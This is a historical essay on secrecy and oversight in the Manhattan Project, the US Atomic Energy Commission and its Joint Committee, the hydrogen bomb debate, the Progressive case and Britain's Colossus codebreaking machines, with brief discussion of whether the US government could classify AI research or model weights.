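Several things helped the spies escape notice. The British had cleared Fuchs, and Groves's staff took their word for it. The FBI and Army intelligence shared the work of finding spies but distrusted each other. The project also needed nearly every good physicist it could get, and many of them had left-wing friends or pasts. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated more on indiscretion than on disloyalty. Compartmentalisation is best at stopping people from learning about work outside their own jobs, but Fuchs's own job gave him most of what he passed on.

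American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949 from wartime Soviet cables, and he confessed the next year. Williams notes in *The Fuchs Case* that the way the authorities had found him was secret. Fuchs's confession led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold, and then to Greenglass. Hall refused to confess, and the government never charged him because it did not want to reveal in court that it could read the cables. The public learned what he had done only in 1995.

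The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Ord says people often estimate that its spies saved it one to two years. The historian David Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet physicists laboriously checked everything in case it was disinformation, but he accepts that they removed a great deal of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is more plausible, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, but nobody can measure how long the programme would have taken without spies. Ord infers that an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would still lose key ideas within about two years.

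### The German bomb and Rotblat's departure

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Germany had started a secret project in April 1939. In April 1942 its physicists built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme that year, partly because it would take too long to affect the war. An accident wrecked the reactor, and the physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

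Ord writes that the Allies did surprisingly little spying on Germany's nuclear work until after the Normandy landings in June 1944. A mission called Alsos then followed the armies across Europe. In Strasbourg late that year, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The historian Houghton also writes that American intelligence discovered that a German bomb would come too late to affect the war.

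Groves was among the first to know, because he ran the intelligence effort from inside his own project. A review in War on the Rocks reports that Houghton considers this central control the key to the effort's success. But it also meant that the general responsible for finishing the bomb controlled the evidence on whether the original reason for building it still applied. In the Texas National Security Review, the reviewer Gallagher finds in Houghton's book a warning against sidelining experts who ask inconvenient questions.

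Goudsmit recalled telling an Army officer that the United States would not need to use its bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Groves had some reason to wait for firmer proof, which came in April 1945 when Alsos found an unfinished reactor and a large stock of uranium. But nobody in charge seems to have seen either discovery as a reason to reconsider the project. The war with Japan continued, and planners had been thinking of Japanese targets since 1943. Wellerstein describes a "mostly-unquestioned assumption" that the first bombs would be used, whether or not the enemy had any.

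Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, reconsidered his involvement. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that he was shocked in March 1944 to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned, apparently from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

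When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the project, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that some of it was invented, but he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He departed in December 1944, and historians generally describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. Chadwick and the security staff heard his reasons, but they could only let him go, not stop the project. His fellow scientists, who were best placed to judge those reasons, did not hear them from him.

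Rotblat later thought most of the others would have stayed anyway. Some wanted to see whether the bomb worked, and others hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific. He may have been right, but because of the promise he had to make, nobody found out whether they would have stayed.

### Scientists against the surprise use of the bomb

Officials had tried from the start to keep the scientists out of policy. In 1941, after Roosevelt gave policy questions to a small group, Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or make suggestions about how the government should use a bomb. Ord considers this a big mistake, because the scientists had thought harder than the politicians about what would follow the war.

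Of the dissenting scientists, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had the best access to political leaders. Hoping to avoid an arms race, he wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In 1944 he made the case in person to Churchill and Roosevelt. Churchill dismissed it. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but in September the two leaders signed a note that rejected openness and called for inquiries into Bohr himself. Ord thinks that in hindsight the plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already inside the project. The leaders didn't know that, so the failure to detect the spies also distorted their decision on Bohr's proposal.

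In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on such questions, and chaired it himself. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It had a scientific panel of four project leaders: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton.

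Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons, and proposed a demonstration instead, in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. They also warned that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, although Groves had thought it might need twenty.

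Franck took the report to Washington but did not manage to see Stimson. Compton left it at Stimson's office with a covering note, in which he pointed out that there was little in the report about the lives an early end to the war might save. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report. The committee did ask its scientific panel whether a demonstration could make Japan surrender, and on 16 June the panel replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The panel's four members were all building the bomb, and the committee had already made its recommendation by the time they considered the idea. Need-to-know rules had also kept from them the facts they most needed, and Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

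Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that the United States should give Japan a few days' warning. He had the rank and access that the Chicago scientists lacked, but he still did not change the outcome.

Szilard tried to reach the President directly, but the White House sent him to Byrnes, whom he met on 28 May. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. The only account of the remark is Szilard's, but if it is accurate, the hidden spending had become an argument for using the bomb.

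In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to consider the danger of an arms race before he decided. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it. In the more common account, Compton passed it to the Army on 24 July and Groves held it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad at the Potsdam conference and never saw it. The Allies' declaration from Potsdam on 26 July warned Japan of destruction but did not mention a new weapon.

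The petitioners did not speak for all the scientists. Teller told Szilard that using the bomb in war might help the public understand how terrible it was. Compton had 150 Chicago scientists polled in July, and only about one in ten opposed any use of the bomb in the war. The largest group, 46%, preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The phrase was ambiguous, and some officials could take it as support for their existing plan, but that plan did not include the pause before full use that this group wanted. Truman was shown neither the poll nor the petition, though he would have learned more from the poll than from the petition alone.

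### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a group under Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger explosion in hydrogen. Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. If this fusion heated the surrounding material enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread around the world.

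Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell Compton, his superior at the time. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The group repeated the calculation at once and found that Teller had used very pessimistic assumptions. The heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so a fire of this kind would go out. The best-known written analysis, by Teller and two colleagues, dates from August 1946, after the United States had exploded five bombs.

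The physicists were right, and they took the danger seriously. Ord objects that they judged it alone. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the group had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He suggests that the project could have set up a second team to repeat the work independently, or a "red team" to make the best case for stopping, neither of which would have required telling the public.

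Ord compares the calculation with a later one that went wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 5 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the yield was three times the prediction. The comparison is only a rough guide to the reliability of the 1942 work, in which scientists studied a different reaction and only needed to determine whether it could sustain itself. But expert insiders still made a serious error about nuclear fusion, even with twelve more years of knowledge.

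German leaders considered a similar question less carefully. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue out of control, and getting no final answer. Speer also said that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. In both countries, no one outside the government and its scientists had a say in how small the risk had to be.

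### What secrecy achieved

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it gave rivals less time to respond. Shapin argues that the biggest secret was that a bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima revealed it. Ord explains that a government had to commit enormous sums without knowing whether they would be enough, and that proof that a bomb worked removed much of this risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. A public American project might have prompted Germany or Japan to try harder, though neither had much spare industrial capacity.

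German espionage barely tested the project's secrecy. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it knew nothing of the American one, since German intelligence may have had reports and disbelieved them. He thinks the Axis powers remained ignorant largely because they had hardly any working spies in the United States, and they missed several prominent leaks. The Soviet Union did have spies, and it knew of the American, British and German projects by early 1942. The secrecy itself was also a clue, because Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals.

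There is better evidence that secrecy protected the decision from challenge. Rotblat could not explain himself to his colleagues, and the scientific panel advised on Japan without knowing the military situation. The petition reached an office and went no further. Even so, more debate might not have saved Hiroshima. Bohr and Bard reached powerful people but failed to persuade them, and most of the officials involved expected the bomb to save lives by ending the war.

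Keeping the bomb secret from Japan until August 1945 made a public debate impossible. Officials could still have given the advisory panel the military intelligence, told the scientists in 1944 what Alsos had found, and sent the President a petition from people who already knew the secret.

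## Atomic energy after 1946: a secret technology under a committee of Congress

After the war, Congress had to decide who would run the laboratories and factories the Army had built in secret. In October 1945, allies of the War Department introduced a bill that would have kept them close to the military. Truman supported it, then privately changed his mind because it gave the armed forces too much power and made it hard for him to dismiss the people in charge. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, wrote the bill that passed instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the congressional committee that the law created.

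### The Act of 1946

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. It transferred the bomb programme to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and the President had to decide at least once a year how much to make. The President also appointed nine civilians to a General Advisory Committee, which gave the commission scientific advice. The armed services had a liaison committee, and the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take its objections to the President.

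The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This information was secret until the commission judged it safe to publish and released it, even if a university physicist had worked it out without government help. Anyone who disclosed it intending to injure the United States could face up to 20 years in prison or, if a jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. The commission could also ask a court to stop a violation before it happened. Yet the same section of the Act called the free interchange of ideas and criticism "essential to scientific progress". A revised Act in 1954 let more companies see the data so that they could build power stations, but it kept automatic secrecy.

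Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members of Congress were torn between their fears for national security and "a distaste for the vast dictatorial domestic powers" that the bill gave the commission's five members. That unease may explain why they accepted an unusually strong committee to watch the commission.

### What the Joint Committee could do

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of the commission's activities. The committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and borrow staff from government departments. It also employed about 20 people of its own, while the law limited most committees to ten. Members did not have to give up a seat on another committee to join, so many stayed for years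 and learned the subject.

The joint committee also had unusual power over legislation. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could send bills to both houses. If the two houses passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. From 1951 the commission had to submit any plan to share restricted information with another country to the committee and wait 30 days. Congress later extended such waiting periods to some contracts and decisions about secrecy. The 1954 Act required the Pentagon to keep the committee informed about its atomic work, and every other agency to answer the committee's questions.

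The wartime leaders of Congress had learned about the bomb only when the Army needed more money. The joint committee insisted on hearing about decisions while officials were still making them, and it often got what it wanted without a vote. In 1961 the scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation".

The joint committee's access came at the expense of the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where they were only after he joined the joint committee in 1971. The military had earlier refused to tell his foreign relations subcommittee which countries the weapons were in. Congress as a whole therefore depended on the joint committee's 18 members to ask the right questions.

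### The hydrogen bomb debate

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed its whole programme, particularly the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb heats hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. The commissioners wrote in a memorandum to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. They acknowledged that the decision was not theirs to make.

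The commission had already asked its scientific advisers for their views. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October. It heard from a State Department official, the commission's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services). The committee knew far more about the military situation than the panel that advised on Japan in 1945 had known.

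Everyone present opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. The majority, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that "the extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal" outweighed any military advantage. Oppenheimer (1949) explained in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* that once scientists had learned to ignite the weapon, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote in a separate statement that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the President to tell the public and the world that it would be wrong to start developing it. The advisers accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but thought the United States could retaliate adequately with its atomic bombs. When they met again in early December, none of them wanted to change the report.

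Other people with access to the secret disagreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that the United States had to find out whether the bomb was possible. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wanted the work to proceed "at highest priority". In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he reasoned that the United States should not give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to acquire. McMahon, who by then chaired the joint committee and was Congress's chief overseer of the programme, was also pressing for more of it. He toured the laboratories and plants, and answered the opponents of an all-out effort in what he called his longest letter to the President.

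Truman made his decision on 31 January 1950, after receiving a report from a special committee of the National Security Council. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he announced that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, which made a disputed choice sound routine. In a letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, he ordered it to find out whether the bomb was feasible and asked that officials release nothing more about it, according to *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). A later official memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, adds that he wanted work on the means of delivery to go ahead at the same time.

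The advisers' objections reached Truman in writing, together with replies from people who knew the same secrets, so he heard a better argument than he had before Hiroshima. But scientists without clearances could not check the technical claims, and voters could not read the moral case against the weapon. The government declassified nearly all of the advisers' report only in 1974, about a quarter of a century after the decision. The physicist Herbert York then concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct, and outsiders could now test their advice against the evidence.

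### Computers for the weapon

Truman had ordered work on a bomb that nobody yet knew how to make. Los Alamos's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) said in August that it was still impossible to tell whether any such weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". The physicists first had to work out how to ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They then had to determine whether the burning would spread along a cylinder of pure deuterium, and how much tritium was needed to start it. They had too few people for the calculations and hoped to move faster once engineers finished the high-speed computers being built. The General Advisory Committee had opposed the project, but its questions prompted the report, so its members were still useful critics.

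The 1946 Act left the commission considerable freedom over purchases for this work. The commission could place research contracts without advertising them if it certified that defence required this. Congress could also let the commission account for part of its budget solely by its own certificate. The appropriations committees still had to provide the money. The joint committee could ask about a computer at any time, but until 1954 the commission had a permanent authorisation, so it did not need the committee to approve its projects in a bill. Congress then began to require such bills for new construction, but did not extend the requirement to everything the commission did until 1963.

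### Oppenheimer's hearing

In 1954, a year after Strauss became chairman of the commission, a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty and reliability ended with the loss of his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed some of the questions that Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, asked about the 1949 advice. Robb quoted the majority's view that a super bomb "should never be produced" and asked Oppenheimer whether the advisers had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer conceded that they had opposed the programme itself, but maintained that they had told the commission their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

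Robb then challenged Oppenheimer's claim that the advisers had been surprisingly unanimous. One of the nine, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had been in Europe and missed the meeting. It was reasonable to check whether Oppenheimer had described the advice accurately, but the questions also made his opinion on a weapon part of an inquiry into whether the government could trust him with secrets. Oppenheimer had to be careful about secrecy even when defending himself, and before reading aloud from Fermi and Rabi's statement, he said he was sure the passage had no security value.

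Advisers to a secret programme need clearances to learn the facts, and the government they advise can revoke them. An expert who loses a clearance can no longer see new evidence and still cannot discuss the old evidence freely in public. The advisers who lost the argument in 1949 kept their access, but after the 1954 hearing a cautious scientist had reason to fear losing that too. The hearing does not show how many scientists kept quiet as a result, and secrecy makes the number hard to find out.

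### Overseer or promoter

The joint committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began urging a cautious commission to expand. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's real distinction was a "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more atomic weapons and more atomic power, and they ignored budget limits that stood in their way. In the 1950s they fought Strauss when he kept information from them. Before confirming his successor, John McCone, in 1958, they got assurances that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

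In 1962 the political scientist H. L. Nieburg reported that the committee's admirers credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, almost all progress in civilian atomic power, and saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals. This gives the committee too much credit for the hydrogen bomb, since the Joint Chiefs and Strauss also pressed hard for it. But Green and Rosenthal were probably right that ordinary committees would have produced a smaller and less advanced programme. The committee also gave elected politicians far more influence over atomic policy than they had during the war.

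Critics objected to how the committee used that influence. Craig Hosmer, one of its own members, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked by the committee's closeness to the commission and the Pentagon, and by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine programme. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The committee settled many questions privately with officials and then presented both houses with a single bill, so other legislators rarely saw alternatives.

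The critics' case is stronger on safety and on the use of weapons than on waste or incompetence. The committee knew a great deal and could change almost anything, as oversight requires, but it lacked members who doubted the programme's purpose. By the early 1970s some members worried about reactor safety, and the committee's united support for nuclear power weakened. Congress split up the commission in 1974, separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The House stripped the committee of its authority in January 1977. The U.S. Code dates the committee's abolition to 20 September 1977, though the Congressional Research Service gives 5 August.

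The same law required officials to keep ordinary committees "fully and currently informed" about atomic energy. Congress used those words again when it set up the intelligence committees in the 1970s. In 2004 the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 nevertheless called intelligence oversight "dysfunctional" and suggested the old joint committee as a model. Besides the wording, the joint committee had drawn its strength from controlling legislation, holding secrets that other members of Congress lacked, and dealing with a subject that few of them wanted to study.

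### The Progressive case

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication. The judge agreed, reasoning that freedom of speech could not protect information destructive enough to endanger life itself. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this the only case in which a court has directly addressed information that is secret from its creation.

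The order did not keep the information secret. A newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter on how the bomb worked, and the government then dropped the case. No higher court reviewed the judge's decision, and it does not bind other courts. Howard Morland, who wrote the magazine article, later objected that the law also covers the use of nuclear weapons. In his view, it denies free-speech protection to discussion of the only public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk.

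### Could the government classify AI research?

The government can already classify its own AI work. The legal dispute is about research by universities and companies, which the government might want to restrict as it restricts nuclear physics. Mark and Scher favour such limits in principle but find serious legal obstacles. They argue that no agency now has the authority, and that recent Supreme Court decisions make judges unlikely to find it in an old statute written for another purpose, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

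That law would then have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have long protected academic research, and would probably protect commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order not to publish is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing such an order only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

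Nuclear weapons come closer to meeting this test because everyone knows what they can do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction, and that courts had set no clear precedent for restraining publication over a speculative danger, even one to human survival. A law covering AI research in general would therefore be very hard to defend. The government would have a better chance with a narrow ban on a particular method, if it had strong evidence that publication would soon cause a disaster.

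The government might find it easier to control the release of AI models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, because people do not use weights to explain ideas to one another. A licensing system could survive in court if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government had to justify each refusal. They also cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in law, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. However, the law on software remains unsettled, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether code or a model's output is speech.

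A ban on publishing research would also be difficult to enforce. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that critics of the analogy stress how widely people use AI and how hard it is to detect. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard. Researchers can share an AI method online and try it on a personal computer, though the largest models need far more equipment. Governments would therefore have to rely more on keeping methods secret than they do with nuclear weapons, and one published letter was enough to defeat such secrecy in 1979.

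## Colossus: Britain's codebreaking computers and their long secrecy

Colossus was a series of electronic machines that Britain built in secret during the Second World War to help break a German cipher. The machines ran at Bletchley Park, the government's codebreaking centre. Officials kept their existence secret for thirty years and the details of their use secret for more than fifty.

### The cipher and its weakness

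The German army's senior commanders sent their most important messages by teleprinter, a machine that sends and prints typed text, with a cipher attachment made by the Lorenz company. The British called the cipher Tunny, and they used Colossus against it, not against the better-known Enigma. Copeland's *Colossus* describes a Tunny message of April 1943 that helped reveal Germany's plan for its offensive at Kursk in Russia. Other messages in 1944 confirmed that the Allies had deceived German planners about where the invasion of France would come.

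Teleprinter code represents each character by five digits, which are either a pulse (1) or no pulse (0). The Tunny machine's twelve wheels generated a stream of characters called the key, which the machine added to the message digit by digit. Two equal digits gave 0 and two different digits gave 1. M is 00111 and N is 00110, so adding the key letter N to the message letter M gave 00001, which is T. The receiving machine generated the same key and added it again, which turned the T back into M.

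To read a message, the codebreakers needed to know the pattern of pins on each wheel and each wheel's starting position. The mathematician Bill Tutte had deduced the machine's structure without seeing it. In November 1942 he found a way to work out the starting positions by exploiting a flaw in the design. Five wheels moved forward with every letter, but another five sometimes all stood still and so contributed the same letter twice in a row.

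Tutte's method tracks changes in a stream of digits, writing 1 where a digit differs from the one before it and 0 where it is the same. Tutte added the first two digits of each character and looked at the changes in that sum. The irregular wheels contributed a 0 about 70% of the time. The German text contributed a 0 about 60% of the time, partly because operators often typed the same character twice. These two contributions cancelled out in roughly 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, of places, and there the changes in the intercepted text matched those made by the regular wheels. A codebreaker could try every starting position of the first two regular wheels and look for one whose changes matched those in the intercepted text slightly more often than chance.

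### A small example of the count

Suppose the British intercept eleven characters. Their first digits are 10011011010 and their second digits are 11110100110. Adding the two rows gives 01101111100, and marking the changes gives 1011000010. Suppose also that the two regular wheels, treated in the same way, produce the repeating pattern 11000. They could have started at any of five places in that pattern, so the codebreaker compares the message with each in turn and counts the digits that agree.

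| Starting place | Digits from the wheels | Agreements with 1011000010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100011000 | 4 |
| 2 | 1000110001 | 4 |
| 3 | 0001100011 | 6 |
| 4 | 0011000110 | 8 |
| 5 | 0110001100 | 4 |

The fourth place is the most likely. In real messages, the right position stood out much less. The first two wheels had 41 and 31 pins, which made 1,271 combined positions, according to Copeland (2004), in *Colossus: Its Origins and Originators*. The right position gave about 55% agreement and the others about 50%. In a message of 5,000 characters, that is 2,750 agreements against 2,500, and chance would seldom change the count by more than about 100. Nobody could see the difference in ten digits, so the method needed long messages and millions of comparisons. Working through a single message by hand might have taken several hundred years.

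The first Colossus read a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second. Its valves (vacuum tubes) acted as very fast switches, reproducing the patterns of the German wheels and counting the agreements. At that speed, the 1,271 passes for a message of 5,000 characters took about 21 minutes. Later machines tested five positions at once and could finish in just over four minutes. Speed mattered because the starting positions changed with every message and, from August 1944, the Germans changed the wheel patterns every day.

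Colossus printed counts, not German text. A cryptographer interpreted the counts, usually working with an operator from the Women's Royal Naval Service. Another section then found the remaining wheel positions by hand and decrypted the message.

### Who backed Flowers

Max Newman, the mathematician in charge of the machine attack on Tunny, first ordered a simpler device called Heath Robinson, which compared two loops of tape. It worked in June 1943, but the tapes stretched and slipped out of step. That February, Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's Dollis Hill research station, had already proposed replacing the second tape with electronics that used between one and two thousand valves. The Post Office also ran Britain's telephones, and Flowers knew from telephone equipment that valves lasted well if left on, though the common view was that so many would keep failing.

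Historians disagree about how Bletchley Park responded to Flowers's proposal. In Copeland's account its staff were incredulous, and Flowers went ahead on his own initiative with support from Gordon Radley, the director of Dollis Hill. In popular versions Flowers also paid for much of the machine himself. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, challenge this story with archival letters. In February 1943 Winston Churchill's chief military adviser wrote to the Post Office on behalf of the Chiefs of Staff, authorising "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for mechanising the attack on Tunny. On 1 March Newman called the proposal "basically the right sort of approach" and was pleased that Dollis Hill would pursue both machines, with Heath Robinson first.

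The letters are better evidence than the memories of Flowers, who was speaking more than thirty years later. Brian Randell, the computer scientist whose research in the 1970s was the basis of the older story, accepted the corrections in *Colossus and the lone genius* (2020). But Haigh and Priestley found no mention of the machine in Bletchley Park's records between April and October 1943, and one codebreaker recalled that funds for it arrived only after Heath Robinson had succeeded. Flowers may well have met doubters, and he ended the war with an overdrawn bank account, but he did not build Colossus behind the government's back.

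People inside the programme could also turn Flowers down. In June 1943 Gordon Welchman, who ran the largest Enigma section, complained of Flowers's "reckless use of valves", and in August he rejected Flowers's electronics for a new Enigma machine. By November Welchman was coordinating all the machines and asking his contacts for parts to finish Colossus. Haigh and Priestley suggest that compartmentalisation may explain the change, since Welchman may not have known earlier that Flowers was doing vital work on Tunny.

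The first Colossus reached Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and did its first job on 5 February. Flowers's diary, which came to light after his death in 1998, and a memo from Newman confirm this timing, though many histories give December 1943, the date Flowers remembered. After weeks of repairs, the machine handled about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Heath Robinson machine. The authorities wanted twelve more by April. The second was working on 1 June, five days before the Normandy landings, and by the German surrender in May 1945 there were ten, with an eleventh almost ready.

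### Dismantling and silence

Copeland writes that Churchill ordered the machines broken up, and calls this "an almighty blow in the face for science". Haigh and Priestley found a more orderly plan. In June 1945, Newman proposed keeping two complete machines, saving the counters and tape readers from the others for computer research, and returning the rest to Dollis Hill for dismantling. Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, followed his advice.

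The two surviving Colossi went to Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the peacetime successor to Bletchley Park. GCHQ staff used them to check tapes of random characters, which British officials needed as keys for their secret messages. Jack Good, a wartime codebreaker, also used one for a job for which the American National Security Agency had planned a new machine. GCHQ dismantled one Colossus in 1959, and the other probably stopped running about a year later. Copeland writes that some of their post-war work is still classified.

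The Official Secrets Act bound everyone involved to silence. Flowers heard people praise ENIAC, an American electronic computer that became public soon after the war, but could not say that he had built a large electronic machine first. He later wrote that he accepted this philosophically at the time.

### How the secret came out

In the early 1970s Randell began investigating the mathematician Alan Turing's wartime work, which he recalled was then a complete mystery (Randell, 2012). His inquiries led him to Flowers. In 1975 the government released a set of photographs of Colossus, and in 1976 Randell described the machine to a startled audience of computer pioneers at Los Alamos. Randell (1980) reprinted the photographs with their official captions.

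Officials then let Flowers describe the hardware of the first machine, but not "the functions which they performed" or the weaknesses in the cipher. A censor made him cut parts of his article, which appeared in 1983. The next large disclosure came in 1996, when the US government declassified some of the papers on Colossus that American liaison officers had sent home during the war. Britain still held back the most important document, a 500-page technical report that Good, Donald Michie and Geoffrey Timms had written in 1945. Britain released the report in June 2000, after a long campaign by Michie.

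Some secrecy remained even after that. Newman's memo on the arrival of the first machine stayed classified until 2004. When scholars published the report as *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015), the US Department of Defense reviewed the editors' notes on the text.

### What officials were protecting

The restrictions on Flowers suggest that the official reason for such long secrecy was to protect the methods of attack. By the late 1970s the government was willing to reveal the electronics, but not these methods. A country that learns how codebreakers defeated one cipher can look for the same flaw in its own. Copeland speculates that GCHQ may have had a more immediate motive. British forces captured many Tunny machines, and if Britain sold some to other countries or companies, it could have read their messages. He offers no evidence that it did.

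The concern about methods is more convincing. In an essay in the 2015 edition, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie argues that Tunny had more in common with later ciphers, which also worked on streams of 0s and 1s, than Enigma did. He regards the attack on Tunny as the first major modern cryptanalysis. Such methods could have remained useful long after the Tunny machines were obsolete. But the Soviet Union, the most obvious adversary after 1945, had known since the war that Britain could read Tunny. John Cairncross, who had already told Moscow about British work on an atomic bomb, worked at Bletchley Park and sent the Soviets Tunny messages.

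This argument also does little to explain why the photographs and the hardware were kept secret. Flowers's circuits revealed nothing about the flaw in the German wheels, and officials eventually treated the two subjects separately when they let him publish. They could have considered doing so much earlier, though disclosing that Britain had a large codebreaking machine would have revealed something about its abilities to other governments.

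### What the secrecy cost

The clearest harm from the secrecy was the loss of credit. Flowers believed that publication would have made his name among engineers, and Tutte received no public recognition for his work on Tunny. Many books credited Colossus to Turing, who had no part in its design. A wartime report describing Colossus as "entirely the idea of Mr. Flowers" could have corrected them, but it remained secret until two years after Flowers died.

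Secrecy also distorted the history of computing. For decades historians left Colossus out and treated ENIAC as the first electronic computer. Then, while the technical records were still closed, admirers made exaggerated claims for Colossus. With access to those records, historians could have debated in the 1950s whether it was a computer. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, conclude that it was neither programmable nor a computer, because it did no arithmetic except counting and its users could not fundamentally change its sequence of operations. Others define a computer more broadly, and Copeland calls Colossus the first large-scale electronic computer.

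The harm to British industry is much harder to establish. Copeland has suggested that if Colossi had been in public hands from 1945, the personal computer and the internet might have arrived a decade or more earlier. That is very unlikely, because engineers had wired Colossus to imitate the Lorenz wheels and it could not usefully multiply. Newman, who knew the machine well and was about to start a computing laboratory, wanted it for its parts.

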